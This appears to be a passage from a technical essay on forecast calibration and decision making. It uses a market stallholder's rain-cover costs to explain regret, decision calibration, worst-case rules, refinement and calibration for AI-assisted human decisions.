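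Now take the days with a forecast of *v*. A straightforward decision maker lost *L*ᵤ(*v*, *ȳ*(*v*)) a day on average. The best single action for those days was the best response to the frequency that actually occurred, and it would have lost *L*ᵤ(*ȳ*(*v*), *ȳ*(*v*)). Forecast-level regret is the difference, averaged over all the groups:

$$\text{regret}_u=\sum_v\frac{n(v)}{T}\Big[L_u\big(v,\bar y(v)\big)-L_u\big(\bar y(v),\bar y(v)\big)\Big].$$

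The right-hand side is the calibration score under the rule *L*ᵤ. For the Brier score, the bracket is (*v* − *ȳ*(*v*))², so the right-hand side equals *K*. For the stallholder's altered log, the bracket is 20 − 10 on each of the 30 days with a 30% forecast and zero on the rest, which gives the 300 found earlier.

A classic decomposition splits the loss that perfect foresight would have avoided into this calibration score and a *refinement* score, which depends only on how well the forecasts sort the days. In both logs, the stallholder paid 980 more than she would have with perfect foresight. In the original log, all 980 came from imperfect sorting. In the altered log, 680 came from imperfect sorting and 300 from taking a misleading number at face value. She could have saved only the 300 by using the same forecasts differently.

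If forecasts are perfectly calibrated, every bracket in the identity is zero, so regret is zero for every payoff function. For forecasts that are only nearly calibrated, the identity also shows why regret has to be small. Write *m* for *ȳ*(*v*). Because the rule is proper, *L*ᵤ(*m*, *v*) − *L*ᵤ(*v*, *v*) is never negative, and adding it to the bracket gives

$$L_u(v,m)-L_u(m,m)\le\big[L_u(v,m)-L_u(v,v)\big]+\big[L_u(m,v)-L_u(m,m)\big].$$

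Within each bracket on the right, the forecast stays fixed and only the frequency of rain changes, by the gap between *v* and *m*. If the decision maker's best and worst payoffs differ by *B*, neither bracket can exceed *B* times that gap. So as the forecasts approach the frequencies, regret goes to zero uniformly over all payoff functions with the same range. Conversely, the Brier score is itself a bounded rule, so if regret goes to zero for all bounded payoff functions, *K* does too. Foster and Hart conclude that calibration is equivalent to no regret for every decision maker with bounded payoffs.

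The payoffs must be bounded. Under the logarithmic score, the loss is −ln *v* when an event with forecast *v* happens. A forecaster who announces a zero chance of rain on a thousand days and is wrong once therefore has an infinite loss, despite an almost perfect calibration score.

### What the argument assumes

The proof replaces the average payoff with the payoff at the average outcome, which requires payoffs to be linear in the outcome. It compares the best response only with other rules that depend on the forecast alone, so someone who can also see the clouds may do better. It also assumes that changing people's actions leaves the outcomes unchanged. This is a safe assumption for a market stall owner, whose decisions don't affect the rain, but less so for drivers, who change the traffic if they all avoid a road because of a forecast.

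A smaller condition is that the stallholder breaks ties the same way each time. Suppose the forecast is 20% on ten days and two of them are wet. Covering the stall on all ten days or on none costs her 200, so she is indifferent and might let her mood decide. If she happens to hire a cover on five dry days and goes without on the other five, she pays 300, even though the forecasts were calibrated and she played a best response every morning. Foster and Vohra impose the same condition and show with a coin-matching game that their result fails without it.

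The remaining assumption is that the record represents the case at hand, and philosophers and statisticians have disputed it for decades.

### One decision and a long record

One objection is that the stallholder is deciding about one day, not a hundred, so the frequency of rain on other mornings shouldn't determine what she does today. *The calibration question* (1984) makes this objection and argues that a long-run frequency has no bearing on the probability of any particular event.

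The objection has some force. If one calibrated forecaster gives a 60% chance for today and another gives 26%, their calibration doesn't show which figure is right. A calibrated record also doesn't prove that a forecaster has any insight into the weather. In their 2021 paper, *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, Foster and Hart describe how to choose each forecast so that its error tends to offset earlier errors, which keeps the record calibrated whatever the weather does. They suggest that "backcasting" would be a more accurate name.

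Calibration doesn't reveal today's true chance of rain, and Dawid doubted that the idea of a true chance was even usable. One proposal was to define it as the frequency of rain on all days identical to today in every relevant respect, but he doubted that anyone could pick out such days or that two forecasters would agree on them. The optimality theorem doesn't require a true chance because it compares policies. Suppose the stallholder hears a forecast of 30% and is tempted to go without a cover. Unless she knows something beyond the forecast that sets today apart from the other days with that forecast, the same reasoning would have applied on all of them, and acting on it would have cost her 900 instead of 600.

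Events are *exchangeable* for someone who thinks their order carries no information, so that every ordering of the same wet and dry days is equally likely. If today is exchangeable with the earlier days that had the same forecast, how often it rained on those days is evidence about today. In the simplest model, which Dawid uses as an example, a person who starts with no view about the frequency and has seen *r* wet days out of *n* should put the chance of rain on the next day at (*r* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Applied to the stallholder's log, the formula gives 12%, 31% and 59% for the three forecasts, each on the same side of her threshold as the forecast itself. A short record gives weaker support for following the forecast. If she had seen only three days with a 10% forecast and one was wet, the formula would give 40%, and she should hire the cover unless she had another reason to trust the forecaster.

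*The calibration question* instead redefines calibration as a property of a person's whole body of opinion, so that every coherent set of opinions is well calibrated. This is little help to the stallholder, since she can't use a test that every coherent forecaster passes to choose which one to follow. A forecaster's own confidence is no better as evidence, so she has to look at the record. Dawid proved that a coherent forecaster who learns each outcome before making the next forecast must be certain of being calibrated in the long run, however bad the record so far. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) likewise concludes that such a forecaster always expects to be calibrated.

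She also has to ask whether today is like the days in the record. Suppose the forecast was 30% on thirty days, and it rained on nine of the first twelve and none of the last eighteen. The record is still perfectly calibrated, but she has good reason to think something has changed. A forecaster whose method guarantees calibration against any sequence offers partial protection, because the guarantee covers future days as well as past ones. If she follows the forecasts for long enough, her average regret will be small even if the climate shifts. But any one day makes almost no difference to that average, so the guarantee gives very little assurance to someone who will use the forecast only once.

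A patient deciding on an operation is in that position, and the only record she has is of other people's cases. Gopalan and Hu describe a risk predictor that is calibrated over the whole population but wrong for a small group with a particular medical history. Dawid's paper describes a suitable check, which is to select past cases by any feature known before the outcome and compare their average forecast with how often the event occurred. Calibration guarantees a match only when the selection depends on the forecast alone. If the predictor fails the check for past patients who share her history, she has a reason to doubt its forecast for her, however good its overall record is.

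## Weaker guarantees that suffice for a particular decision

Calibration covers every possible decision maker, so it is a stronger guarantee than any one of them needs. In the stallholder's altered log, the 30% forecasts were too high and the 60% forecasts too low, but she hired a cover on all of those days, so the errors cancelled out. A forecaster who knows the stallholder's decision can aim directly for forecasts whose errors cancel out across the days on which she takes the same action.

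The weaker guarantee removes the most conditions when a forecast covers many possible outcomes. Suppose a skin lesion has seven possible diagnoses, and the forecast gives each a probability that is a multiple of 10%. There are 8,008 such forecasts, and calibration imposes a separate condition on each one in use. A doctor who only has to decide whether to treat needs two conditions, one for the forecasts that lead to treatment and one for the rest.

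### Best-response regions

The *best-response region* of an action is the set of forecasts to which that action is a best response:

$$R_a=\{\,v : u(a,v)\ge u(b,v)\ \text{for every action } b\,\}.$$

The stallholder has two regions of forecasts. She goes without a cover when the forecast is below 20% and hires one when it is above. A fixed rule for ties assigns 20% itself to one of the regions.

When payoffs are linear in the outcome, every region is *convex*, which means that a mixture of two forecasts in the region is also in the region. Suppose *a* is a best response to both *v* and *w*, and mix them with weights *λ* and 1 − *λ*. For any other action *b*,

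$$\begin{aligned}u(a,\lambda v+(1-\lambda)w)&=\lambda u(a,v)+(1-\lambda)u(a,w)\\&\ge\lambda u(b,v)+(1-\lambda)u(b,w)=u(b,\lambda v+(1-\lambda)w).\end{aligned}$$

When payoffs are linear in the forecast, an action that was a best response on each of many days is also a best response to the average of those days' forecasts. This can fail when payoffs are not linear. For example, an outdoor concert organiser who goes ahead only between 15 and 25 degrees would cancel at a forecast of 10 or 30, but go ahead at the average of 20.

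### Decision calibration

Forecasts are *decision calibrated* for someone if they are right on average over each of her best-response regions:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf 1\{P\in R_a\}\,(Y-P)\big]=0\quad\text{for every action } a.$$

The indicator **1** equals 1 when the forecast is in the region and 0 otherwise. In the altered log, the forecasts add up to 5 wet days over the 50 days when the stallholder went without a cover, and to 9 + 12 = 21 over the 50 days when she hired one. Both totals equal the number of days it actually rained, so the forecasts are decision calibrated for her, although they are not calibrated.

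The term comes from Zhao, Kim and colleagues, in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (2021), who defined it slightly differently. They wanted users to know in advance how much their decisions would cost. For a loss function *ℓ* and a rule *δ* from forecasts to actions, their condition is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\delta(P),\hat Y)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\delta(P),Y)\big],$$

where *Ŷ* is an imaginary outcome drawn from the forecast probabilities and *Y* is the real one. For one person who follows her own best response, this is a single equation, and it can hold while she makes an expensive mistake. Suppose only 4 of the stallholder's 50 covered days turn out wet, and 5 of the uncovered ones. The forecasts implied a bill of 1,500, and she pays exactly that, because a cover costs 20 in any weather. But going without on the covered days would have cost her 400 instead of 1,000, so her swap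 regret is 600.

The condition on regions, which Noarov and colleagues use, rules this out. If the forecasts are right on average over each region, she can estimate the loss from every swap as well as from her own policy. Kiyani and colleagues call this version a slight strengthening of the original.

The difference disappears when the forecast is meant for enough different decision makers. Zhao and colleagues define their requirement for a family of loss functions: the estimate for each loss must be accurate under the best-response rule of every member of the family. If the family contains all losses with a given number of actions, this amounts to requiring that the forecast have no bias on any region of any member. Tang and colleagues note that work on omniprediction often relies on a weaker requirement, decision outcome indistinguishability, under which the estimate for each loss must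 be accurate only under that loss's own best-response rule.

Zhao and colleagues also work out whom two popular calibration standards for image classifiers protect. *Confidence calibration* requires that when the likeliest class is given a probability of 80%, that class is correct 80% of the time. This is equivalent to decision calibration for people who either name a class or abstain, if a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and abstaining has a fixed smaller loss. *Classwise calibration* applies the same requirement to the probability of each class separately, which protects people whose loss depends only on whether one particular class occurs. Neither standard protects a doctor whose treatment decision depends on the combined probability of two malignant conditions.

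### Why small errors over each region mean low swap regret

Forecasts are rarely exactly right on average over a region, so Noarov and colleagues bound the regret that the remaining errors can cause. Let *n*ₐ be the number of days on which the decision maker chose action *a*, and let *p̄*ₐ and *ȳ*ₐ be the average forecast and average outcome on those days. Suppose that the errors over those days add up to at most *α*ₐ in each entry of the forecast, and that any action's payoff changes by at most *L* times the largest change in any entry of the outcome.

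If she had played *b* instead of *a* on all those days, her total gain would have been

$$\begin{aligned}\sum_{t:\,a_t=a}\big[u(b,y_t)-u(a,y_t)\big]&=n_a\big[u(b,\bar y_a)-u(a,\bar y_a)\big]\\&\le n_a\big[u(b,\bar p_a)-u(a,\bar p_a)\big]+2L\alpha_a\\&\le 2L\alpha_a.\end{aligned}$$

The first line follows from linearity. The second replaces the average outcome with the average forecast, which changes each of the two payoffs by at most *Lα*ₐ/*n*ₐ. The third line uses convexity: *p̄*ₐ is an average of forecasts in *R*ₐ, so it is also in *R*ₐ, and *a* is at least as good as *b* there. Adding up the gains for all actions and dividing by the number of days *T* gives

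$$\text{swap regret}\le\frac{2L}{T}\sum_a\alpha_a .$$

The bound depends on the number of actions but not on the number of different forecasts. Noarov and colleagues' algorithm, which a later section describes, keeps the error over each region close to the square root of the number of days in it. If the errors were exactly that size, the bound for *K* actions would be largest when she played them all equally often, at 2*L*√(*K*/*T*) per day. For four actions and 10,000 days, that is 0.04*L*.

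Swap regret can also be zero when the errors over the regions are large. Since payoffs are linear, it is zero as long as the average outcome over each region falls inside that region. The stallholder would have no swap regret if it rained on more than 20% of the covered days. Foster and Hart describe a similar case with a threshold of one half, in which the outcome can average 0.2 when the forecast is 0.7. Without decision calibration, however, the stallholder cannot predict her costs.

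### One record and three traders

Whether the altered log is good enough depends on who uses it. Suppose the trader at the next stall also stands to lose 100 on a wet day but pays 30 for a full cover. She can instead pay 10 for a partial cover, which limits her loss from rain to 55. She does best with no cover when the chance of rain is below about 22%, the partial cover from there to about 36%, and the full cover above that.

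| Forecast | Days | Wet days | Cost without a cover | Cost with partial cover | Cost with full cover | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 5 | 500 | 775 | 1,500 | None |
| 30% | 30 | 3 | 300 | 465 | 900 | Partial |
| 60% | 20 | 18 | 1,800 | 1,190 | 600 | Full |

She uses the partial cover only on the days with a 30% forecast, so the errors at 30% and 60% no longer cancel. Going without cover on those 30 days would have cost 300 instead of 465, so her swap regret is 165.

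The proof shows where the 165 comes from. If the 30% forecasts had been right, the partial cover would have cost her 795 over those days and going without would have cost 900, an advantage of 105 for the partial cover. But there were six fewer wet days than forecast. Each wet day that didn't happen saved her 55 with the partial cover and would have saved her 100 without it, a difference of 270 over the six days. Subtracting the advantage of 105 leaves 165. The general bound is much looser. With *L* = 100 and an error of six wet days in each of two regions, it allows a swap regret of 2,400 over the log, because it is calculated as if every error did the most harm possible and leaves out the chosen action's initial advantage.

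The first stallholder has no swap regret on the same log, but she has a forecast-level regret of 300. She might have noticed her mistake on the 30% days by watching a third trader, who pays 20 for a cover and has only 40 to lose. His threshold is 50%, so he protects his goods only on days with a 60% forecast. If she had copied him, she would have paid 1,200 instead of 1,500.

Noarov and colleagues call this loss *type regret*. It is the most that someone could have gained by following the forecast with another person's payoff function *u*′ instead of her own:

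$$\text{type regret}=\max_{u'}\ \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[u(a^*_{u'}(p_t),y_t)-u(a^*_{u}(p_t),y_t)\big],$$

where *a*\*ᵤ(*p*) is the best response to *p* for someone with payoff function *u*. No swap rule can imitate the third trader, because he acts differently on the 30% and 60% days and the stallholder does not.

If *α*ₐ and *α*′ₐ are the errors over her regions and over the other person's, her type regret towards that person is at most

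$$\frac{L}{T}\sum_a\big(\alpha_a+\alpha'_a\big).$$

The reasoning is similar to that for swap regret. When the errors over her regions are small, she can estimate what her own choices earn, and when the errors over his are small, she can estimate what his choices would earn her. According to the forecasts, her choice is at least as good as his every day. In the altered log, the errors over her regions are zero, but the errors over his are not. Below his threshold the forecasts add up to 14 wet days and it rained on 8, while above it they add up to 12 and it rained on 18. If the forecasts had also been right on average over his regions, she would have gained nothing by copying him.

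A forecaster can extend this protection to any list of people by checking all of their regions. If the list includes every possible threshold, the forecasts must be fully calibrated. The days with a forecast of exactly 30% are what remains when you remove the days with forecasts below 30% from the days with forecasts up to 30%, so if neither of those groups has any bias, the 30% days have none either.

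### Recalibrated image classifiers

Zhao and colleagues tested decision calibration on neural networks that classify images. Their procedure repeatedly finds the most biased division of the forecasts into regions and shifts the forecasts in each region by the average error there. They measured the gap between the loss a user would expect from the forecasts and the loss the user incurred, relative to the size of the loss function.

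The network classified images of skin lesions from the HAM10000 dataset into seven categories with about 90% accuracy. Zhao and colleagues imagined a hospital deciding whether to treat each lesion, with a high loss for leaving a malignant one untreated. Over random splits of the data, the hospital's actual loss was generally much greater than the forecasts implied. After recalibration, the actual loss almost matched the loss implied by the forecasts.

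They then drew 500 loss functions at random, each with three actions. Recalibration reduced the average and largest gaps by more than Dirichlet calibration, an established method, did. The losses themselves fell only slightly and accuracy rose by 0.40%, so the main benefit was that users could predict their losses better.

The other test used ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, and networks that other researchers had trained. Zhao and colleagues recalibrated on 40,000 images, tested on 10,000, and varied the number of classes from 10 to 1,000. With 1,000 classes the gap still shrank, but by less, and the procedure needed more rounds and was more prone to overfitting. Dirichlet calibration got worse by much more as the number of classes grew. The benefits persisted on deliberately corrupted images, although the recalibration had used clean ones. Random losses test a wide range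 of decisions, but they lack the structure of real decisions, in which similar diseases usually call for similar treatment.

### The worst case that a guarantee allows

Decision calibration tells the stallholder that it will rain on 21 of the 50 days when she hires a cover. It doesn't tell her how those wet days divide between the 30% and 60% forecasts. Kiyani and colleagues ask what a cautious person should do with a guarantee of this kind. Let *q*(*v*) be the average outcome when the forecast is *v*, and let *Q* be the set of all functions *q* that are consistent with the guarantee. The cautious decision maker chooses the rule from forecasts to actions whose worst average payoff is highest:

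$$\max_{\phi}\ \min_{q\in Q}\ \mathbb{E}\big[u(\phi(P),q(P))\big].$$

For the stallholder, the worst case for each rule depends on where the 21 wet days fall.

| Forecasts on which she hires a cover | Cost if every forecast is right | Cost in the altered log | Worst-case cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% and 60% (best response) | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 60% only | 1,800 | 1,200 | 3,000 |
| 30% only | 2,300 | 2,900 | 3,100 |
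| None | 2,600 | 2,600 | 2,600 |
| All | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

If she hires a cover only on the 60% days, for example, all 21 wet days might fall on the 30% days. The table omits three rules. Each adds a cover on the 10% days to the rule in one of the middle three rows, which always costs her another 500. The best response is the rule with the lowest worst-case cost.

Kiyani and colleagues prove that this holds for every decision maker with linear payoffs whose forecasts are decision calibrated. Over each region, a straightforward decision maker always plays the same action and the guarantee fixes the average outcome, so her payoff is the same for every *q* in *Q*. One possibility in *Q* is that every forecast is exactly right, and then no other rule earns more than the best response. Another rule's worst-case payoff is no higher than what it earns under this possibility, so it can't exceed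 the best response's worst-case payoff. A stronger guarantee makes *Q* smaller but never excludes this possibility, so the conclusion still holds.

Calibration supports a different claim, that no other rule would have earned more on the days that occurred. If the forecasts are only decision calibrated, no other rule can guarantee more, but another may well earn more. In the altered log, hiring a cover only on the 60% days would have earned more, but the stallholder had no reason to choose that rule if she knew only the guarantee. Once she has seen the log and expects the pattern to continue, the argument for following the 30% forecasts no longer applies, because she knows more than the guarantee.

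She can reach the same answer without being a pessimist. If she thinks each forecast is as likely to be too high as too low, by similar amounts, then the frequency of rain she expects at each forecast is the forecast itself. With linear payoffs, the best response to the forecast then also has the highest expected payoff.

The proof needs even less than decision calibration, because it uses only the fact that the guarantee fixes the payoff of the best response. The single equation for one's own policy also fixes that payoff. So best-responding was worst-case optimal in the record with only 4 wet days among the 50 covered days, even though it left the stallholder with a swap regret of 600. In an October 2025 preprint, Kiyani and colleagues described decision calibration as a "minimal" threshold for trusting forecasts. In the version published in 2026, they call it "tractable" instead.

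### When the guarantee does not match the decision

Often the decision maker has to accept whatever guarantee the forecaster offers. Kiyani and colleagues describe a guarantee by a list of test functions *h*₁, …, *h*ₖ of the forecast, each of which has to satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}\big[h_i(P)\,(Y-P)\big]=0.$$

For decision calibration, the tests are the indicators of the best-response regions. For full calibration, every function is a test.

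To find the cautious rule, they reverse the order of the choices. An adversary first chooses *q*, and the decision maker then plays her best response to it. By a theorem of Sion, the order makes no difference to the value of the problem. Write val(*p*) for the highest payoff that she can get if the outcome averages *p*. The adversary wants to make the average of val(*q*(*P*)) as low as possible without violating any of the tests. This is a convex problem, and giving each test a multiplier *λ*ᵢ, which acts as a price on violating it, allows the adversary to solve it separately for each forecast:

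$$q^*(v)\in\arg\min_{p}\Big\{\mathrm{val}(p)+p\cdot\sum_{i=1}^{k}h_i(v)\,\lambda_i\Big\}.$$

The cautious decision maker plays a best response to *q*\*(*v*) rather than to *v*. She computes the multipliers once, and each new forecast then requires only a small calculation. If several actions are equally good against *q*\*(*v*), she has to choose among them, or randomise, in the way that protects her against other possibilities in *Q*.

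Many forecasters correct their forecasts so that they are right on average within each of several ranges, or bins. With this guarantee, the cautious rule takes its simplest form, which is to act on the average forecast for the bin. Suppose the stallholder knows only that forecasts below 40% are right on average, and so are those above. The 80 forecasts below 40% average 17.5%, which is under her threshold, so she should go without a cover on all of those days, even those with a 30% forecast, when she would have used one if she trusted each forecast. She then pays 1,800 however the wet days are distributed within the bins. Following each forecast would cost 1,500 if they were all right, but 2,400 if the 14 wet days in the lower bin all fell on days with a 10% forecast.

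If the guarantee covers only the overall average, there is a single bin with an average of 26%, and she should hire a cover every day. Kiyani and colleagues show that if each condition for decision calibration is off by at most *ε* and there are *m* actions, the worst case of the best response falls short of the highest attainable worst case by at most a multiple of *mLε*.

### The price of caution on two datasets

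Some guarantees are a by-product of training. Suppose a model's final layer is linear, and it has been trained until small changes to that layer no longer reduce the average squared error. The product of forecast and error then averages zero, so the forecast passes the test *h*(*v*) = *v*. Kiyani and colleagues used this guarantee to compare the cautious rule with the best response on two datasets.

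In one experiment, a planner chooses how much capacity to provide for a bicycle-sharing scheme (0.8, 1.0 or 1.2 times the normal level) given a forecast of the day's riders. In the other, an investor chooses a multiplier of 0.6, 0.75 or 0.9 given a forecast of house prices in a Californian district. The payoff was 0.9 times the multiplier times the outcome, minus a cost that rose with the multiplier, and outcomes were rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Kiyani and colleagues trained a small neural network on 60% of the data, used 20% to compute the cautious rule, and tested both rules on the rest. They then changed the outcomes in the test data to create the worst case for each rule that the guarantee still allowed.

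| Test data | Bicycles, best response | Bicycles, cautious rule | Housing, best response | Housing, cautious rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.474 | 0.463 | 0.216 | 0.207 |
| Worst case for the cautious rule | 0.402 | 0.410 | 0.160 | 0.164 |
| Worst case for the best response | 0.393 | 0.412 | 0.155 | 0.166 |

On unchanged data, the cautious rule reduced the average payoff by about 2% for the bicycles and 4% for the houses. In the worst case for the best response, it raised the payoff by about 5% and 7%. Kiyani and colleagues constructed these shifts to do as much damage as possible, so the results confirm the theory but don't show how often such shifts happen. A planner who cares about her average payoff and expects either unchanged conditions or the worst case for the best response should prefer the cautious rule only if she thinks the worst case is more than about 37% likely.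 For the investor, the threshold is 45%.

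## Uninformative forecasts and what the decision maker already knows

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still tell people almost nothing, for example by announcing 26% on every morning of the stallholder's log. The stallholder would hire a cover every day, which she could have done without a forecast if she knew roughly how often it rains in her town. She would pay 2,000, compared with 1,500 using the forecasts of 10%, 30% and 60%, which were no better calibrated.

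Calibration guarantees only that the decision maker can't do better with the same forecasts than by acting as if they were correct. She might still save money with more informative forecasts, or by combining the forecasts with something else she knows.

### Refinement

The split of a forecaster's score into calibration and refinement is easiest to derive for the Brier score, the average squared error. Take the days with a forecast of *v*, and let *m* be the share of them that were wet. Write each error *v* − *y* as (*v* − *m*) + (*m* − *y*), square it, and average over the group. The cross term averages to zero because the outcomes in the group average *m*, which leaves

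$$\frac{1}{n(v)}\sum_{t:\,p_t=v}(v-y_t)^2=(v-m)^2+m(1-m).$$

Averaging over all the groups gives

$$\text{Brier score}=K+\underbrace{\sum_v\frac{n(v)}{T}\,\bar y(v)\big(1-\bar y(v)\big)}_{\text{refinement}} .$$

*K* is the same calibration score as before, and the refinement score is low when, for each forecast, the days that received it were nearly all wet or nearly all dry.

| Forecasts | Calibration score | Refinement score | Brier score | Stallholder's cost |
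|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26% every day | 0 | 0.192 | 0.192 | 2,000 |
| Original log | 0 | 0.156 | 0.156 | 1,500 |
| Altered log | 0.030 | 0.090 | 0.120 | 1,500 |

The altered log, in which only 3 of the 30% days and 18 of the 60% days were wet, has the best Brier score even though it is the only log with a calibration error. Foster and Hart prove that every proper scoring rule splits in the same way, and that the refinement score is the lowest score possible from relabelling the groups. In the altered log, this score is reached by replacing 30% with 10% and 60% with 90%, and the stallholder would then pay 1,200. Anyone with the record can make this correction, but relabelling cannot separate the wet days from the dry ones within a group.

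DeGroot and Fienberg showed in 1983 that a more refined calibrated forecaster is worth at least as much to every decision maker. Their definition of "more refined" is stricter than having a lower score. Forecaster A is at least as refined as forecaster B if someone who hears only A's forecasts could imitate B's with the help of a random device. Let *f*ₐ(*v*) be the share of days on which A announces *v*, and *f*ᵦ(*w*) the share on which B announces *w*. The imitator replaces *v* with *w* with probability *h*(*w*|*v*), chosen so that

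$$f_B(w)=\sum_v h(w|v)\,f_A(v),\qquad w\,f_B(w)=\sum_v h(w|v)\,v\,f_A(v).$$

The first equation makes each imitated forecast as common as the real one, and the second makes it rain equally often after both.

A listener who hears A can imitate B's forecast and act on that, which earns the same on average as following B. Because A is calibrated, no rule for using A's forecasts, including this one, earns more on average than the best response to them, so following A earns at least as much as following B. David Blackwell published a theorem in the early 1950s showing the converse, that if A is worth at least as much as B in every decision problem, the imitation must be possible.

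Suppose a second forecaster can't tell the 30% days from the 60% days in the original log and gives 42% for all of them. The stallholder hires a cover at 30%, 42% or 60%, so she pays 1,500 either way. The trader who pays 20 for a cover and has 40 to lose hires one only when the forecast is above 50%. He pays 960 in total if he uses the original forecasts and covers his goods on the 60% days. His total rises to 1,040 if he uses the second forecaster's, because he never hires a cover.

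Many pairs of forecasters can't be ranked this way. Foster and Hart give a ten-day example with five wet days, in which both forecasters are perfectly calibrated. The first forecasts a 20% chance of rain on five days, one of them wet, and 80% on the other five, four of them wet. The second forecasts 50% on six days, three of them wet, and correctly forecasts 0% or 100% on the other four.

| Forecasts | Cost to the stallholder (cover 20, loss 100) | Cost to a trader with a dearer cover (50, loss 100) |
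|---|---|---|
| 20% and 80% | 200 | 350 |
| 0%, 50% and 100% | 160 | 400 |

The second forecaster does better on the Brier score, but the first does slightly better on the spherical score, which is also a proper scoring rule. Someone choosing between the forecasters therefore has to consider her own payoffs.

### A look at the sky

Suppose the forecast is a 50% chance of rain every day and half the days are wet, so it is calibrated. The stallholder can also look at the sky each morning. Half the mornings are grey, with a 90% chance of rain, and the rest are bright, with a 10% chance.

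If she trusts the forecast, she hires a cover every day and pays 20. If she also looks at the sky, she pays 20 on grey days and goes without a cover on bright ones, which costs her 10 on average. Her overall average is then 15 a day. This doesn't contradict the optimality theorem, which covers only rules based on the forecast alone.

Extra information is worth something only if it sometimes changes what the decision maker does. If the sky had indicated either a 70% or a 30% chance of rain, she would have hired a cover in both cases and gained nothing from looking. She can even lose by using information that the forecaster has already taken into account. Suppose a 15% forecast allows for the grey cloud she can see overhead, so that it rains on 15% of grey days with that forecast. The cloud then gives her no reason to hire a cover. She needs to know how often it rains for each combination of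 forecast and sky.

The computer scientist Jessica Hullman (2024), writing on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, argues that casual statements of the theorem hide this limitation. If the decision maker can use only the forecast, she writes, the sufficiency of calibration "can seem to border on tautological". Yet hospitals often keep doctors in charge because they expect doctors to have information that a model lacks, such as how a patient seemed in conversation. If the doctor had nothing to add, the hospital could automate the decision. A doctor may also notice when the model's assumptions no longer hold. Hullman leaves open whether doctors' extra knowledge improves decisions.

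She also points out that doctors have to answer for individual decisions. A doctor accused of negligence may need to show that no better choice was available for this patient. A model's calibration is weak evidence of that, since another calibrated model might have given the same patient a very different risk estimate.

The charge of tautology is partly fair, since the best response wins by definition once the outcomes drop out of the proof. But whether a forecaster is calibrated is an empirical question. Hullman's main point is still correct, because the theorem gives people no reason to ignore relevant knowledge of their own and doesn't show how much a forecast will help them. One commenter on Hullman's post argued that only a trial could show this, and cited a randomised trial in which a sepsis warning system cut the median time to antibiotics from 3 hours to 2.3.

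### Trusting a model more as its confidence rises

People who combine a forecast with their own judgement seem likely to follow a policy in which a rise in the forecast or in their own confidence never makes them less willing to act. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, call such a policy *monotone*. They prove that even with a perfectly calibrated model, in some cases every monotone policy is worse than the best policy.

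The stallholder could face this problem with an 80-day record. A forecast of 50% might mean that a rain front is due overnight, and by morning it will either be over the town or have missed it.

| | Forecast 30% | Forecast 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Bright sky | 6 of 20 days wet | 2 of 20 days wet |
| Grey sky | 6 of 20 days wet | 18 of 20 days wet |

The forecasts are calibrated, since it rained on 12 of the 40 days with a 30% forecast and 20 of the 40 with a 50% forecast. Her own judgement is also sound, since it rained on 60% of grey days and 20% of bright ones. Her cheapest policy costs 1,400 and is to go without a cover only when the sky is bright and the forecast is 50%. On bright mornings, she therefore hires a cover at 30% but not at 50%. The best monotone policies cost 1,600, the same as ignoring the sky and following the forecast.

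Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez show that the problem can arise even if the model gives the true probability of the outcome given everything it has access to. Their remedy is a condition called *human-alignment*. For any two levels of the person's confidence *h* ≤ *h*′ and of the model's *b* ≤ *b*′,

$$P(Y=1\mid h,b)\le P(Y=1\mid h',b').$$

When this condition holds, some monotone policy is optimal, at least for yes-or-no decisions in which people do better when the decision matches the outcome. If the condition fails only slightly, some monotone policy is nearly optimal. The person still has to learn which policy is best, and *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) proves that perfect alignment makes this faster.

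The 2023 paper compares this theory with 15,063 judgements by 471 people in the United States. They dated paintings, spotted sarcasm in online comments, identified cities from photographs, and guessed whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Each person stated their confidence before and after seeing a model's confidence. On average, the higher the model's confidence, the more people moved towards it, whatever they had thought at first. This fits the assumption that people use monotone policies.

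Seeing the model's confidence improved people's judgements on all four tasks, but they outperformed the model alone only on the cities task, where its confidence was best aligned with theirs. On the paintings task, people ranked a random pair of positive and negative cases correctly 72.7% of the time on their own and 82.0% with the model's help, compared with 86.7% for the model alone. These results are suggestive at best of a benefit from alignment, because the four tasks differ in many other ways and no one varied the alignment within a task.

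### Building private knowledge into the forecast

The forecaster can solve the problem by taking account of what the decision maker knows. *Multicalibration*, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018 as a standard of fairness, requires forecasts to be calibrated within every group in a chosen collection. If the groups are bright and grey days, the condition is

$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid P=v,\ \text{sky}=s]=v$$

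for every forecast *v* and each kind of sky *s*. In the 80-day record, a forecaster who knew the sky would replace 50% with 10% on bright days and 90% on grey ones. The stallholder could then follow the forecast without looking up and pay 1,400.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that forecasts are human-aligned if they are calibrated within each level of the person's own confidence. If the calibration is exact, the chance of the outcome equals the forecast at every level, so it rises with the forecast and, for a given forecast, doesn't depend on the person's confidence. In practice, the person has to report a judgement before seeing the forecast, and the forecaster needs enough past cases at each level.

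Foster and Hart prove a similar result for the setting in which an adversary chooses the weather. Each day the forecaster sees a reference signal *b*, which could be the sky or a rival's forecast, before announcing a forecast *c*. To *calibeat* the reference is to achieve a Brier score no worse than the reference's refinement score, which is the best it could have scored with perfect relabelling. *Complete calibeating* asks for more. In the long run, outcomes must average *c* over the days with each combination of signal and forecast:

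$$\bar y(b,c)=c .$$

Foster and Hart prove that this is equivalent to having no regret, for every bounded payoff function, even against rules that use both the signal and the forecast. The argument is the same as for ordinary calibration, except that it groups the days by signal as well as by forecast. The regret against this wider set of rules has two parts:

$$\text{regret with signal}=\text{forecast-level regret}+\text{value added by the signal}.$$

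For the stallholder who hears 50% every day, the first part is 0 and the second is 5 a day. Complete calibeating brings both to 0 in the long run.

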